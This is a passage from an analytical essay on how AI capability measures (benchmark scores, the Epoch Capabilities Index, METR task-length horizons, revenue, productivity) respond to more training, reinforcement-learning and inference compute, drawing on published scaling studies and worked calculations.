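| 25 tokens | 14% | 37% | 50% | 79% |
| 250 tokens | 0.0000002% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 9% |

All three rows describe the same model and the same fall in loss, seen on different stretches of the S-curve.

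### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that the chance of getting each token right is independent of the others. In practice, an early mistake often spoils everything after it, though a good model sometimes corrects it. Most questions can also be answered correctly in many different wordings, so a model can give a low probability to any particular one and still be right. Finally, L is an average over all kinds of text, and the tokens that decide a hard mathematics question may be much less predictable than average.

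Real tests also mix easy and hard questions, which stretches the S-curve over a wider range of compute. On a test with four options per question, the curve starts at 25% because a model can guess, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

Reasoning models are a more obvious exception. They may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and doing so helps them get more questions right. If applied to everything they write, the formula would predict that they almost never answer correctly.

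The formula also makes progress look far too slow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. Training compute for frontier models grows about 5x a year, or 25x in two years, and the formula allows a gain of at most 18 points from a 25x increase. More pre-training compute, acting through the average loss, therefore can't be the main reason that models went from failing these tests to nearly perfect scores so quickly. Either better methods and longer reasoning produced much of the improvement, or errors on test questions fall faster than the average loss, or both.

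### Sudden abilities

The bottom row of the table is relevant to an older dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If most abilities appeared this way, any forecast of what another 100x of compute would bring would be close to worthless.

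Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. A common scoring rule gives no credit for a sum unless every digit is right. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, performance on the same arithmetic problems improved smoothly with model size. More than 90% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

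For the 250-token answer, the probability of getting each token right rises steadily from 92% to 99% over the millionfold increase in compute. But on a test with 1,000 such questions, the model would probably score zero both today and with 100x more compute. It would get about one question right with 1,000x more and about 90 with 1,000,000x more.

This reply is a convincing argument against the idea that something abrupt must happen inside the model. It is less reassuring for anyone who needs the complete answer, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. It does make forecasting easier for developers, though not for outsiders who see only the scores, because developers can record the probability a model assigns to the correct answer and see it increase long before the score rises above zero.

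### Curves fitted to real tests

Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, fitted S-curves to models' scores on BIG-Bench and on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions. Average scores over many tasks were fairly predictable. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score on a hard subset of BIG-Bench, and by 18 points for individual tasks. Scores were especially hard to forecast on tests where models had not yet reached the steep part of the curve.

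*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a handful of underlying factors accounted for most of the differences between models' scores across different tests. Within certain families of models, these factors rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Both studies came before reasoning models, so their fitted curves are weak evidence about today's systems, but their approach is still used. If scores on each test follow an S-curve as ability rises, researchers can convert them to a common ability scale with no ceiling, then measure how ability on that scale changes with compute.

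### An index without a ceiling

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues developed the method behind it. They assume that a model with capability C gets the following score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The number α sets how steeply the score rises with capability, and is lower for benchmarks whose questions vary more in difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks have some tested models in common, the fit allows comparisons between models that never took the same test.

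On this scale, a model can gain as much by going from 98% to 99% as by going from 50% to 67%, because both double its odds of a correct answer. This agrees with the formula for a single answer. Near the top of its S-curve, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining errors, so the error rate plotted against compute falls in a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

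The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, yet the capabilities it estimates rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This is evidence for log-linear returns, but it isn't fully independent. Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped formula partly because earlier work, including Owen's, had found that scores follow an S-curve as compute grows. They also warn that the relationship may not really be linear.

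The published index is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But a point has no meaning outside the index, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes as the trade-off for combining so many benchmarks. The index also reduces each model to one number, which hides specialisation. For example, Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that involves working out where a picture was taken.

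### How many points a tenfold increase adds

Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute at about 6.5, meaning that 1% more compute makes a model about 6.5% more capable. This looks like sharply increasing returns because they define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, so each extra ECI point multiplies capability by about 2.7. On the ECI itself, the same elasticity means a gain of 6.5 points each time compute is multiplied by e, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase (6.5 × 2.303).

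If Epoch AI had placed its two reference models 2 points apart instead of 20, the same data would have given an elasticity of 0.65 instead of 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the elasticity depends on this choice, which cancels out in their own calculation. But because of that dependence, comparing the 6.5 with one can't show whether returns are diminishing.

A bigger problem is that the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of compute. It is the slope of a line through many different models, and Cunningham and colleagues mention no adjustment for algorithms. The slope therefore includes some of the gains from better methods, as would a curve drawn from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Comparing only two models can instead make compute look useless. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and, by Ho and colleagues' estimate, used about a fifth of the training compute, yet it scores 150 to Grok 4's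 147.4 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

Ho and colleagues made a cleaner comparison within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, where models of several sizes were trained with the same methods and data. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units on their original scale each time compute was multiplied by e (about 2.72). Across all models, regardless of method, the increase was 0.22 units, which they consider biased upwards for the reason just given.

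To convert these slopes, we can use the two reference models. On the original scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so 0.84 units correspond to 20 points and one unit to about 24. The conversion puts OpenAI's o3 at 146.7, almost exactly its published score of 146.8. It isn't perfectly stable, because *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set the 150 mark by GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, while Epoch AI's later table gives 150 to the high setting. Still, it is good enough to compare the estimates:

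| Source of the slope | Points per tenfold | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 models only | 7 | 13 | 20 | 39 |
| Average of three Llama generations | 9 | 18 | 28 | 55 |
| All models, Ho and colleagues | 12 | 24 | 36 | 72 |
| All models, Cunningham and colleagues | 15 | 30 | 45 | 90 |

Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, at 167, a difference of about 41 points. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, 100x more compute would add almost three quarters of that difference, 1,000x slightly more than all of it, and 1,000,000x more than double it. At the Llama average, 100x would add less than half of the difference, 1,000x two thirds of it, and 1,000,000x one and a third times as much.

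The lower slope better estimates the effect of compute alone. Grok 4 used 25x the compute of GPT-4 and scores about 22 points higher. At 15 points per tenfold increase, compute alone would explain 21 of those points, leaving only about 1 for more than two years of better algorithms, better data and the introduction of reasoning. At 9 points per tenfold increase, compute would explain 13 and everything else 9, which is more believable. The higher slope still roughly describes how scores have risen as compute and methods improved together.

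Even the Llama average is uncertain, because it rests on four models per generation and the slopes for the three generations range from 0.12 to 0.20. The newest generation has the lowest slope. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why, and they trust that estimate less than the other two. If the lower slope reflects a real flattening at larger scale, a millionfold increase in compute would add 39 points instead of 55.

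### From error rates to task length

The other widely used measure without a ceiling is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

Fogelson and colleagues set out a simple mechanism, which they take from work by Sinha and colleagues, for how fewer errors lead to longer tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, the model fails at each with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to the required success rate q gives

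n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

A model with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task and an 80% chance of completing a 22-step task. Both lengths double if the error rate falls to 0.5%, and double again with the next halving.

If errors per step fell as fast as the reducible loss, task length would grow as training compute raised to the power 0.154, the Chinchilla exponent. A 100x increase in compute would then double the length of the tasks a model could complete. Measured task lengths have grown faster with compute than this.

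### The measured slope

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the elasticity from two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Like Ho and colleagues, they compared models of different sizes within a family, where the algorithms are nearly the same. They fitted a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, but one slope for all of them. Across 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute, this slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of task length.

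The fit was good, but the line levelled off at the top. Whitfill and colleagues thought this might be because Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on the same body of text, instead of giving the larger ones more. They used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the compute needed to reach each model's loss with the best balance of model size and training data, then repeated the fit with those figures. The share of variation explained rose to 94.9%, and the elasticity was about 0.454. A tenfold increase in training compute therefore makes the tasks that models can complete about 2.8 times longer, even if algorithms don't improve.

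That elasticity is about three times what the step-by-step argument predicts from the loss. One possible reason is that the average loss counts every token equally, while errors may fall faster on the few tokens that decide whether a task succeeds. Larger models may also be better at noticing and fixing their mistakes, which the formula doesn't allow for. The measurement also has weaknesses, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the task lengths from benchmark scores. For the Llama models they also had direct results on METR's tasks, but from a less careful evaluation than METR's usual ones.

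The ECI work offers a partial check on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises linearly with capability on their original scale. The relationship explained 85% of the variation among models, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Each unit of capability multiplies task length by e^3.69, or about 40. In index points, this is close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb that task length doubled with every 5 points. Multiplying 3.69 by each model family's slope gives an elasticity of 0.44 for Llama 3.1 and 0.55 for Qwen 2.5, close to Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. The average of the three Llama generations is higher, at 0.62.

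The table shows how much longer tasks would become under each estimate, with algorithms held fixed.

| Basis of the estimate | Elasticity | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla loss and independent steps | 0.154 | 2x | 3x | 8x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 0.454 | 8x | 23x | 530x |
| Three Llama generations, through the ECI scale | 0.62 | 17x | 72x | 5,200x |

The gains implied by the two measured slopes differ by a factor of two at 100x compute and a factor of ten at 1,000,000x. All the elasticities are below one, so returns are diminishing in the economist's sense. But if a model can do one-hour tasks today, an 8x increase in task length takes it to a full working day, and a 530x increase takes it to about three months of full-time work.

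The figures for the millionfold increase also depend on the straight line continuing far beyond the data. Whitfill and colleagues tested a curve whose slope could change with scale. It fitted slightly better, explaining 97.2% of the variation, and its elasticity fell as compute rose. They treat this as weak evidence because it comes from only two families, but even a gentle bend would change the figures substantially over six orders of magnitude.

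### What happens if compute grows more slowly

So far, these estimates have held algorithms fixed, but algorithmic research needs compute as well. Whitfill and colleagues built a model of both effects. Task length Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

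E is the compute spent on experiments. The parameter λ describes how strongly research responds to that compute, and β how much harder new improvements become to find as A grows. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute. The growth rates are then related by

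growth of Y = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

The elasticity is the one from the Llama and Qwen test, and the second factor adds the contribution from algorithms. If both factors are constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. Whitfill and colleagues argue that they are constant because both task length and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. For OpenAI, the two rates were almost equal, so a tenfold increase in R&D compute came with nearly a tenfold increase in task length. In the model, with an elasticity of 0.454, extra training compute accounts for a little under half of that increase on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms account for the rest.

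By design, the model has no separate input for researchers, human or artificial, so it can't represent a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress no longer depends on more compute. In a rough calculation that adds human researchers, Whitfill and colleagues find that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing at its recent pace and that AI systems don't take over their work.

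Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press. Under those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then grows more slowly. The 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033, instead of in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because models are further from reaching them when the slowdown begins.

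This forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in R&D compute has the same effect as the last. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced the straight line with the slightly bending curve, the delays grew because each further increase in task length needed more compute than before. The delay for one-week tasks at a 50% success rate rose from two years to seven.

Whitfill and colleagues may instead have overestimated the delays, because their forecast assumes that past growth was steady. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities grew nearly twice as fast after April 2024, and they note that METR's doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four that year. If compute growth didn't speed up to match, the historical ratio of capability growth to compute growth is too low for recent models.

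## Why the choice of measure decides whether the gain looks small or large

Much of the disagreement about scaling arises because test scores have a ceiling and task length doesn't. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows exponentially, and prove which measures will eventually show no gap between the two.

### The theorems

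Each year, effective compute grows by a factor of a for the fixed-budget developer and b for the frontier developer, with b > a > 1. Both start from C₀. P(C) is performance as a function of compute, and the proofs require it to be differentiable and never to fall as compute rises. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if, for every choice of a, b and C₀,

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

and "mighty" otherwise. The difference on the left is also what the poorer developer would gain in year t from (b/a)ᵗ times more compute. On a meek measure, then, even an ever-growing multiple of compute ends up buying nothing.

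Any performance measure P that has an upper bound is meek. Both developers' compute grows without limit and P never falls as compute increases, so both performances approach the same least upper bound and the gap between them shrinks to zero.

*Unbounded measures.* Suppose P has no upper bound, and its rate of change with respect to log log C eventually only rises or only falls. Then P is meek if and only if

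P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The double logarithm is the dividing line because, under it, the gap between two exponentially growing amounts of compute approaches a constant. The logarithms of the two amounts are t log b + log C₀ and t log a + log C₀, and their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking logarithms again turns that ratio into a difference. With the paper's growth rates, a is about 3.8 and b about 11.4, so the difference approaches 0.6.

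Very few measures in use grow as slowly as log log C. Multiplying Grok 4's compute by 1,000,000 would raise log log C only from 4.12 to 4.32 (in natural logarithms). A score that rises with log C is mighty, and so is any growing power law. A further theorem shows that the classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although convergence then takes longer.

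A measure can count as "mighty" even if returns diminish. On a measure that grows as log log C, each further 100x of compute adds less than the one before, and the gain tends to zero. The theorems also describe an infinitely distant future, so we can't use them to estimate how much the next two, three or six orders of magnitude will bring.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate how the gap between a frontier developer and one with a fixed budget changes over time, using a stylised version of METR's data. The two start level at GPT-4, and the length of task the frontier model can do doubles every seven months. With their constants, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and falls below 3 points after ten years, but the gap in task length never closes. At the three-and-a-half-year peak, the frontier model can do six-hour tasks and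 the fixed-budget model can do one-hour tasks. After ten years, the frontier model can do tasks of about 14,000 hours, or seven working years, and the fixed-budget model can do tasks of about 67 hours.

### One ability on two scales

Many abilities that are scored on a bounded scale can also be measured on an unbounded one. Reliability, for example, can be measured as a percentage or in "nines". A model that is right 99% of the time has two nines, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has three. With an error rate of ε, the number of nines is log₁₀(1/ε). If errors fall as a power of compute, the number of nines rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, without limit. At the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, each additional nine takes about 3 million times as much compute.

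Win rates can similarly be converted into a measure called Bradley-Terry strength, which can keep growing even though the win rate can't exceed 100%. Each game is treated as a lottery in which each player holds a number of tickets equal to their strength, and one ticket is drawn to decide the winner. A player with strength γ₁ therefore beats one with strength γ₂ with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). The Elo ratings used in chess are this strength on a logarithmic scale, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength.

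The table shows three such pairs. The first and last use the Chinchilla exponent and assume that errors fall as fast as the reducible loss. The middle pair ignores draws and uses the historical slope for chess programs, which *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) puts at 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Measure | Today | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
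|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 99% | 99.51% | 99.65% | 99.88% |
| Nines of reliability | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Win rate against today's program | 50% | 94% | 98.5% | 99.98% |
| Bradley-Terry strength | 1 | 16 | 65 | 4,300 |
| Errors per step | 1% | 0.49% | 0.35% | 0.12% |
| Steps completed half the time | 69 | 140 | 200 | 580 |

The right measure depends on how the model is used. Suppose a company has a model process a million invoices a year at 99% accuracy and pays $10 to fix each mistake, for a total of $100,000 a year. A 100x increase in compute would save it about $51,000, and no amount of compute could save it more than $100,000, so per cent correct is the right measure for this company. That would change if higher reliability let the company delegate longer jobs that it currently can't. Fogelson and colleagues give a similar example of two software engineers. One checks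 an AI agent's code at regular intervals and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, while the other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible.

The choice of measure also affects whether the harm from a misbehaving model looks bounded. The share of tasks on which it misbehaves can't exceed 100%. But if more capable models do more damage each time they misbehave, the expected harm can keep growing even while misbehaviour becomes rarer.

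### Chess, Go and the weather

It is hard to give a single answer for chess, because a cheap phone can now beat any human player while the best programs keep getting stronger. Thompson and colleagues collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period when the computing power in use grew about a hundred-million-fold. They measured compute spent while playing, in positions examined per second, so their results are closer to describing inference than training. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The slope of 242 points includes some of the benefit of better algorithms, since it runs through many different programs, but IBM's Deep Blue team had expected a similar 200 points from hardware alone.

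Thompson and colleagues estimate from the same programs that the elasticity of Elo with respect to compute is 0.05, and they present low values like this as evidence of strongly diminishing returns. The elasticity of Bradley-Terry strength is 242/400, or about 0.6. The twelvefold difference comes entirely from the scale, because Elo ratings, like the ECI, have no natural zero.

In chess, the benefit of another 100x in compute depends on the opponent. In July 2021, the top program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. If the two rating lists are comparable, the program should already score about 98% against a human with that peak rating, and 100x more compute would add less than 2 percentage points. Against an equally strong program without the extra compute, the same 100x would raise its score from 50% to 94%.

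Spending on chess computers suggests that most of the people paying for them cared about how they did against humans. The cost of the hardware peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov, and then fell, even though ratings kept rising. Strength may also have a ceiling. A program that plays perfectly can't improve, and Fogelson and colleagues cite experiments on simpler board games in which Elo levelled off as players did more computation per move.

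In Go, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points, almost the same as in chess, but differences in compute explained only 49% of the variation. Better algorithms are probably one reason, since a new search method introduced in 2006 greatly improved Go programs.

The error in a temperature forecast is easy to understand and has an obvious lower limit of zero. The US weather service's three-day temperature forecasts were off by 5.8°F on average in 1972 and by 3.0°F in 2017, and each tenfold increase in computing power came with an improvement of about a third of a degree. If that trend continued from 3.0°F, the error would fall to 2.3°F with 100x more compute, 2.0°F with 1,000x and 1.0°F with 1,000,000x. Three more tenfold increases would bring it to zero, which can't happen, so the improvement from each tenfold increase must shrink before then.

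Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, but this is the value of having forecasts at all, not the value of making them another third of a degree more accurate. A farmer deciding whether to harvest before a frost may gain nothing from that extra accuracy in most weeks and save a crop in one.

Gains on a bounded measure can still justify enormous spending. The share of exploratory wells that strike oil can't exceed 100%, yet the big oil companies in the study had more powerful supercomputers than the weather service. An offshore well costs about $650 million on average, so each percentage point added to the success rate is worth roughly $6.5 million per well.

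### Thresholds and contests

For a single buyer, the value of a better model may jump at one threshold rather than rise gradually. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each potential customer pays for a model only if it meets that customer's minimum quality. More compute then adds value for a customer only when it brings the model up to that minimum. Across many customers with different minimums, the jumps add up to a smoother curve whose shape depends on how those minimums are spread. If most of them lie just above what today's models can do, the next 100x increase in compute could be worth more than the last. The paper leaves the degree of diminishing returns as an adjustable parameter, so it can show what would follow from each shape but not which one the market has.

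Some dangers have thresholds too. Fogelson and colleagues mention models that can reliably reproduce a software vulnerability or guide a novice through steps towards a biological weapon. Much of the harm may become possible once a model crosses such a threshold, and developers on small budgets would cross it later as chips and algorithms improve. The number of targets an attacker can hit has no such threshold, so even misuse doesn't belong entirely on one side of the division.

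In winner-takes-all contests, only rank matters. If a government awards a contract to whichever model scores highest, a lead of 0.1 points is worth as much as a lead of 20. Such contests don't fit the meek and mighty categories, because the reward depends on several developers' models at once. Even if all scores converge towards 100%, the developer with the most compute could keep winning by smaller and smaller margins.

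When luck also plays a part, the chance of winning depends on relative strength. At the chess slope, a developer with 100x its rival's compute would win 94% of the time. If the rival also scaled up 100x, each would win 50% of the time. In such contests, compute can be extremely valuable to each developer even though developers as a group gain nothing from the extra spending. That developers will pay a lot for compute is therefore poor evidence that models are becoming more useful to everyone else.

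### Compute and revenue

Money seems a natural way to settle which measure tracks value. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), reports that the company's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year. She argues that compute leads to better models and products, which bring in the revenue that pays for more compute, and that more compute in those years would have brought faster growth.

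Ord doubts that compute drives revenue in this way. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he notes that the chart implies revenue grows almost exactly in proportion to compute (an elasticity of almost exactly 1). He finds it hard to believe that revenue, which also depends on competitors, prices and the supply of new customers, would follow such a simple law, especially through the change from pre-training to reasoning models. He accepts the figures but thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, or that the company sets prices so that revenue keeps up with investment. He also notes that it isn't clear which kinds of compute the chart includes.

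Reverse causation is a strong objection, and three data points can't rule it out. Ord's comparison with the loss exponent of 0.05 is less convincing, because revenue could rise steeply with small improvements in loss. Another reason not to read the chart as a scaling law is that much of OpenAI's compute serves customers, so part of the relationship may only reflect that serving ten times as much demand takes ten times as many chips. Gigawatts also understate the growth in compute, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. If OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold over roughly the same two years, as Epoch AI estimates, the elasticity would be closer to 0.8.

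Revenue has kept growing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in one quarter. Friar writes that companies have to commit to compute years in advance, so tripling within three months looks more like customers responding to better products than a result of newly installed chips.

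We can compare this revenue growth with the growth in capabilities. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If rising capability caused all of OpenAI's revenue growth in the latest year, each point raised revenue by about 8%. The same calculation for Anthropic in 2025 gives about 17%. The estimates differ by a factor of two even though both companies were selling models near the frontier, which suggests that much of the growth had causes other than capability. Using the lower figure, and the 9 points per tenfold increase in compute within the Llama families, revenue would grow about 4x with 100x more training compute, 9x with 1,000x and 76x with 1,000,000x. These multiples are probably too high, because the calculation attributes all revenue growth to capability, including growth from new products and from customers who had not tried AI before.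 But they show how a steady gain of a few index points could add more revenue each time.

Buyers' choices between models give more direct evidence that capability has value, but they don't show how much value a given gain in capability adds. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, found that expensive models attracted heavy use and that low prices alone didn't make a model popular. The data cover only one platform's customers, who may choose a model for its reputation or stability as well as its capability.

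In the same thread as Ord's reply, Ben West asked what evidence there is on how value changes with capability. He described a naive rule based on METR's measure, in which people earn a constant hourly wage, so a task twice as long is worth twice as much. Under this rule, the 0.454 elasticity of task length would make a model trained with 100x more compute about eight times as valuable per task. West considers the rule implausibly simple. It could overstate the gain, because some week-long projects are easy to split into short tasks that weaker models can already do, or understate it, because other projects are worth far more than their parts would be separately.

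In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had to choose measures for predicting when AI could fully automate coding. It gave most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, partly because the level of uplift that would correspond to full automation is clearer than the level of revenue or the task length. Revenue is also a less direct measure of coding ability than uplift.

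### A measure chosen before the experiment

The choice of measure affects how large a gain looks, but not how much compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. Under the Chinchilla assumption, going from 99% to 99.9% correct takes about 3 million times more compute, whether we call the improvement 0.9 percentage points or one more nine. Someone who knows what level of performance they need can therefore ask how much compute it takes to reach it, whichever measure they use.

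Researchers can also avoid choosing a flattering measure by committing to what they will measure before seeing the results. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, preregistered an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic work tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Graders with experience in each field scored the work, and participants earned double pay for good scores. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with a 6.3% reduction in the time taken.

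If that rate continued, 100x more compute would cut the time by 12%, 1,000x by 18% and 1,000,000x by 32%. A worker who now takes 25 minutes over a task would save about 3 minutes in the first case and 8 in the last. Output per hour would rise by 14%, 22% and 48%. These returns are small even though speed has no upper limit, and they are far below the gain from having a model at all, which raised basic earnings per minute by 81%. Small percentages still add up across a whole economy, and Merali estimates that continued progress in models could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade if running them stays cheap.

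The experiment probably understates what better models can do. Participants used a text-only chatbot with few tools, and the tasks took about 26 minutes on average, so the experiment couldn't measure a model's ability to finish a week-long project. On tasks that required several steps with outside software, the gain from AI was much smaller and not statistically significant.

The quality results also depend on whether the models work alone. When Merali had them complete tasks on their own, the quality of their output rose with training compute, but when people used the models, the quality of the finished work stayed about the same from one generation to the next. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work seems good enough. If so, the low return in the experiment comes partly from how people work with the models, and employers who let a model finish a task alone might see a larger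 return.

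## What a tenfold increase buys in reinforcement learning and in thinking time

The Chinchilla law covers only pre-training. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning (RL) and on letting finished models reason for longer before they answer. Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that both are poor substitutes for pre-training. Each GPT generation historically used about 100x more pre-training compute than the last. Ord estimated that an equally large gain would take about 1,000x more thinking on every question, or 1,000,000x more RL compute.

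### How reinforcement learning uses compute

In the method most public studies use, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program marks each one right or wrong. The training software then makes the model more likely to write the answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to write the others.

Models learn slowly from reinforcement learning (RL) because it gives them little feedback. In pre-training, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas an RL attempt may run to 10,000 tokens and receive a single score. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training does.

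The model learns nothing from many groups of answers, because when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, none beats the average. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 16 answers per problem in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. At that group size, a problem that the model solves 1% or 99% of the time produces a mix of right and wrong answers only 15% of the time, while at 50% nearly every group is mixed. We should therefore expect progress on a fixed set of problems to follow an S-curve, slow while the problems are too hard and again once they are too easy.

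### Ord's argument, step by step

Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest against thinking compute, and the other plots it against RL compute. In both, compute is on a logarithmic axis that covers about a 100-fold increase. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more thinking compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. Ord concludes that the RL line is half as steep, so raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

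This step is easier to check in odds. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16, and going from a third to two thirds multiplies them by 4. Each tenfold increase in thinking therefore quadruples the odds and each tenfold increase in RL doubles them, and four doublings make 16. (If the lines stayed straight in percentage points instead, RL would need about 4,000x.)

Later models seem to fit this pattern. In a chart from the launch of OpenAI's o3, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as RL increases 10,000-fold, so the odds of a correct answer again roughly double with each tenfold increase. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, close to the factor of 3.2 (the square root of 10) that Ord's rule predicts.

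The last step compares inference with pre-training. Based on a 2021 study of board games by Jones and work by Epoch AI, Ord takes 1,000x more inference compute to be worth about as much as 100x more training compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching that 100x would take about 1,000,000x more RL compute.

The table shows what these rates imply for a test on which a model now scores 50%, if they hold over the whole range.

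| Where the extra compute goes | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after more RL | 80% | 89% | 98.5% |
| Score after more thinking | 94% | 98.5% | 99.98% |
| Pre-training increase that the RL is worth | 4.6x | 10x | 100x |
| Pre-training increase that the thinking is worth | 22x | 100x | 10,000x |

### Slopes read from unlabelled charts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the difference in slopes interesting but says it is hard to draw strong conclusions from it, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, there are only a few data points, and scaling trends often depend on details of the setup.

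The evidence for the thinking-time slope is broader than the evidence for the RL slope. Ord finds similar gains from thinking on another AIME test with an Anthropic model, and on a test of abstract puzzles. His RL curves all come from OpenAI and show AIME scores. He also compares OpenAI's models on software engineering and science questions, but the GPT-5 comparison assumes that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3.

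The comparison between o1 and o3 may also reflect improvements other than RL. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says he thinks OpenAI built the two on different base models, though he thinks the newer base model wasn't much better. To the extent that it was better, RL compute deserves less credit than Ord gives it.

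However, Ord may give RL too little credit for the gains from longer reasoning. By his own account, most of the improvement from the first round of reasoning training came from letting the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. A base model told to think 30 times as long wouldn't get the same result, so part of the gain he attributes to inference depends on earlier RL.

### The exchange rate with pre-training

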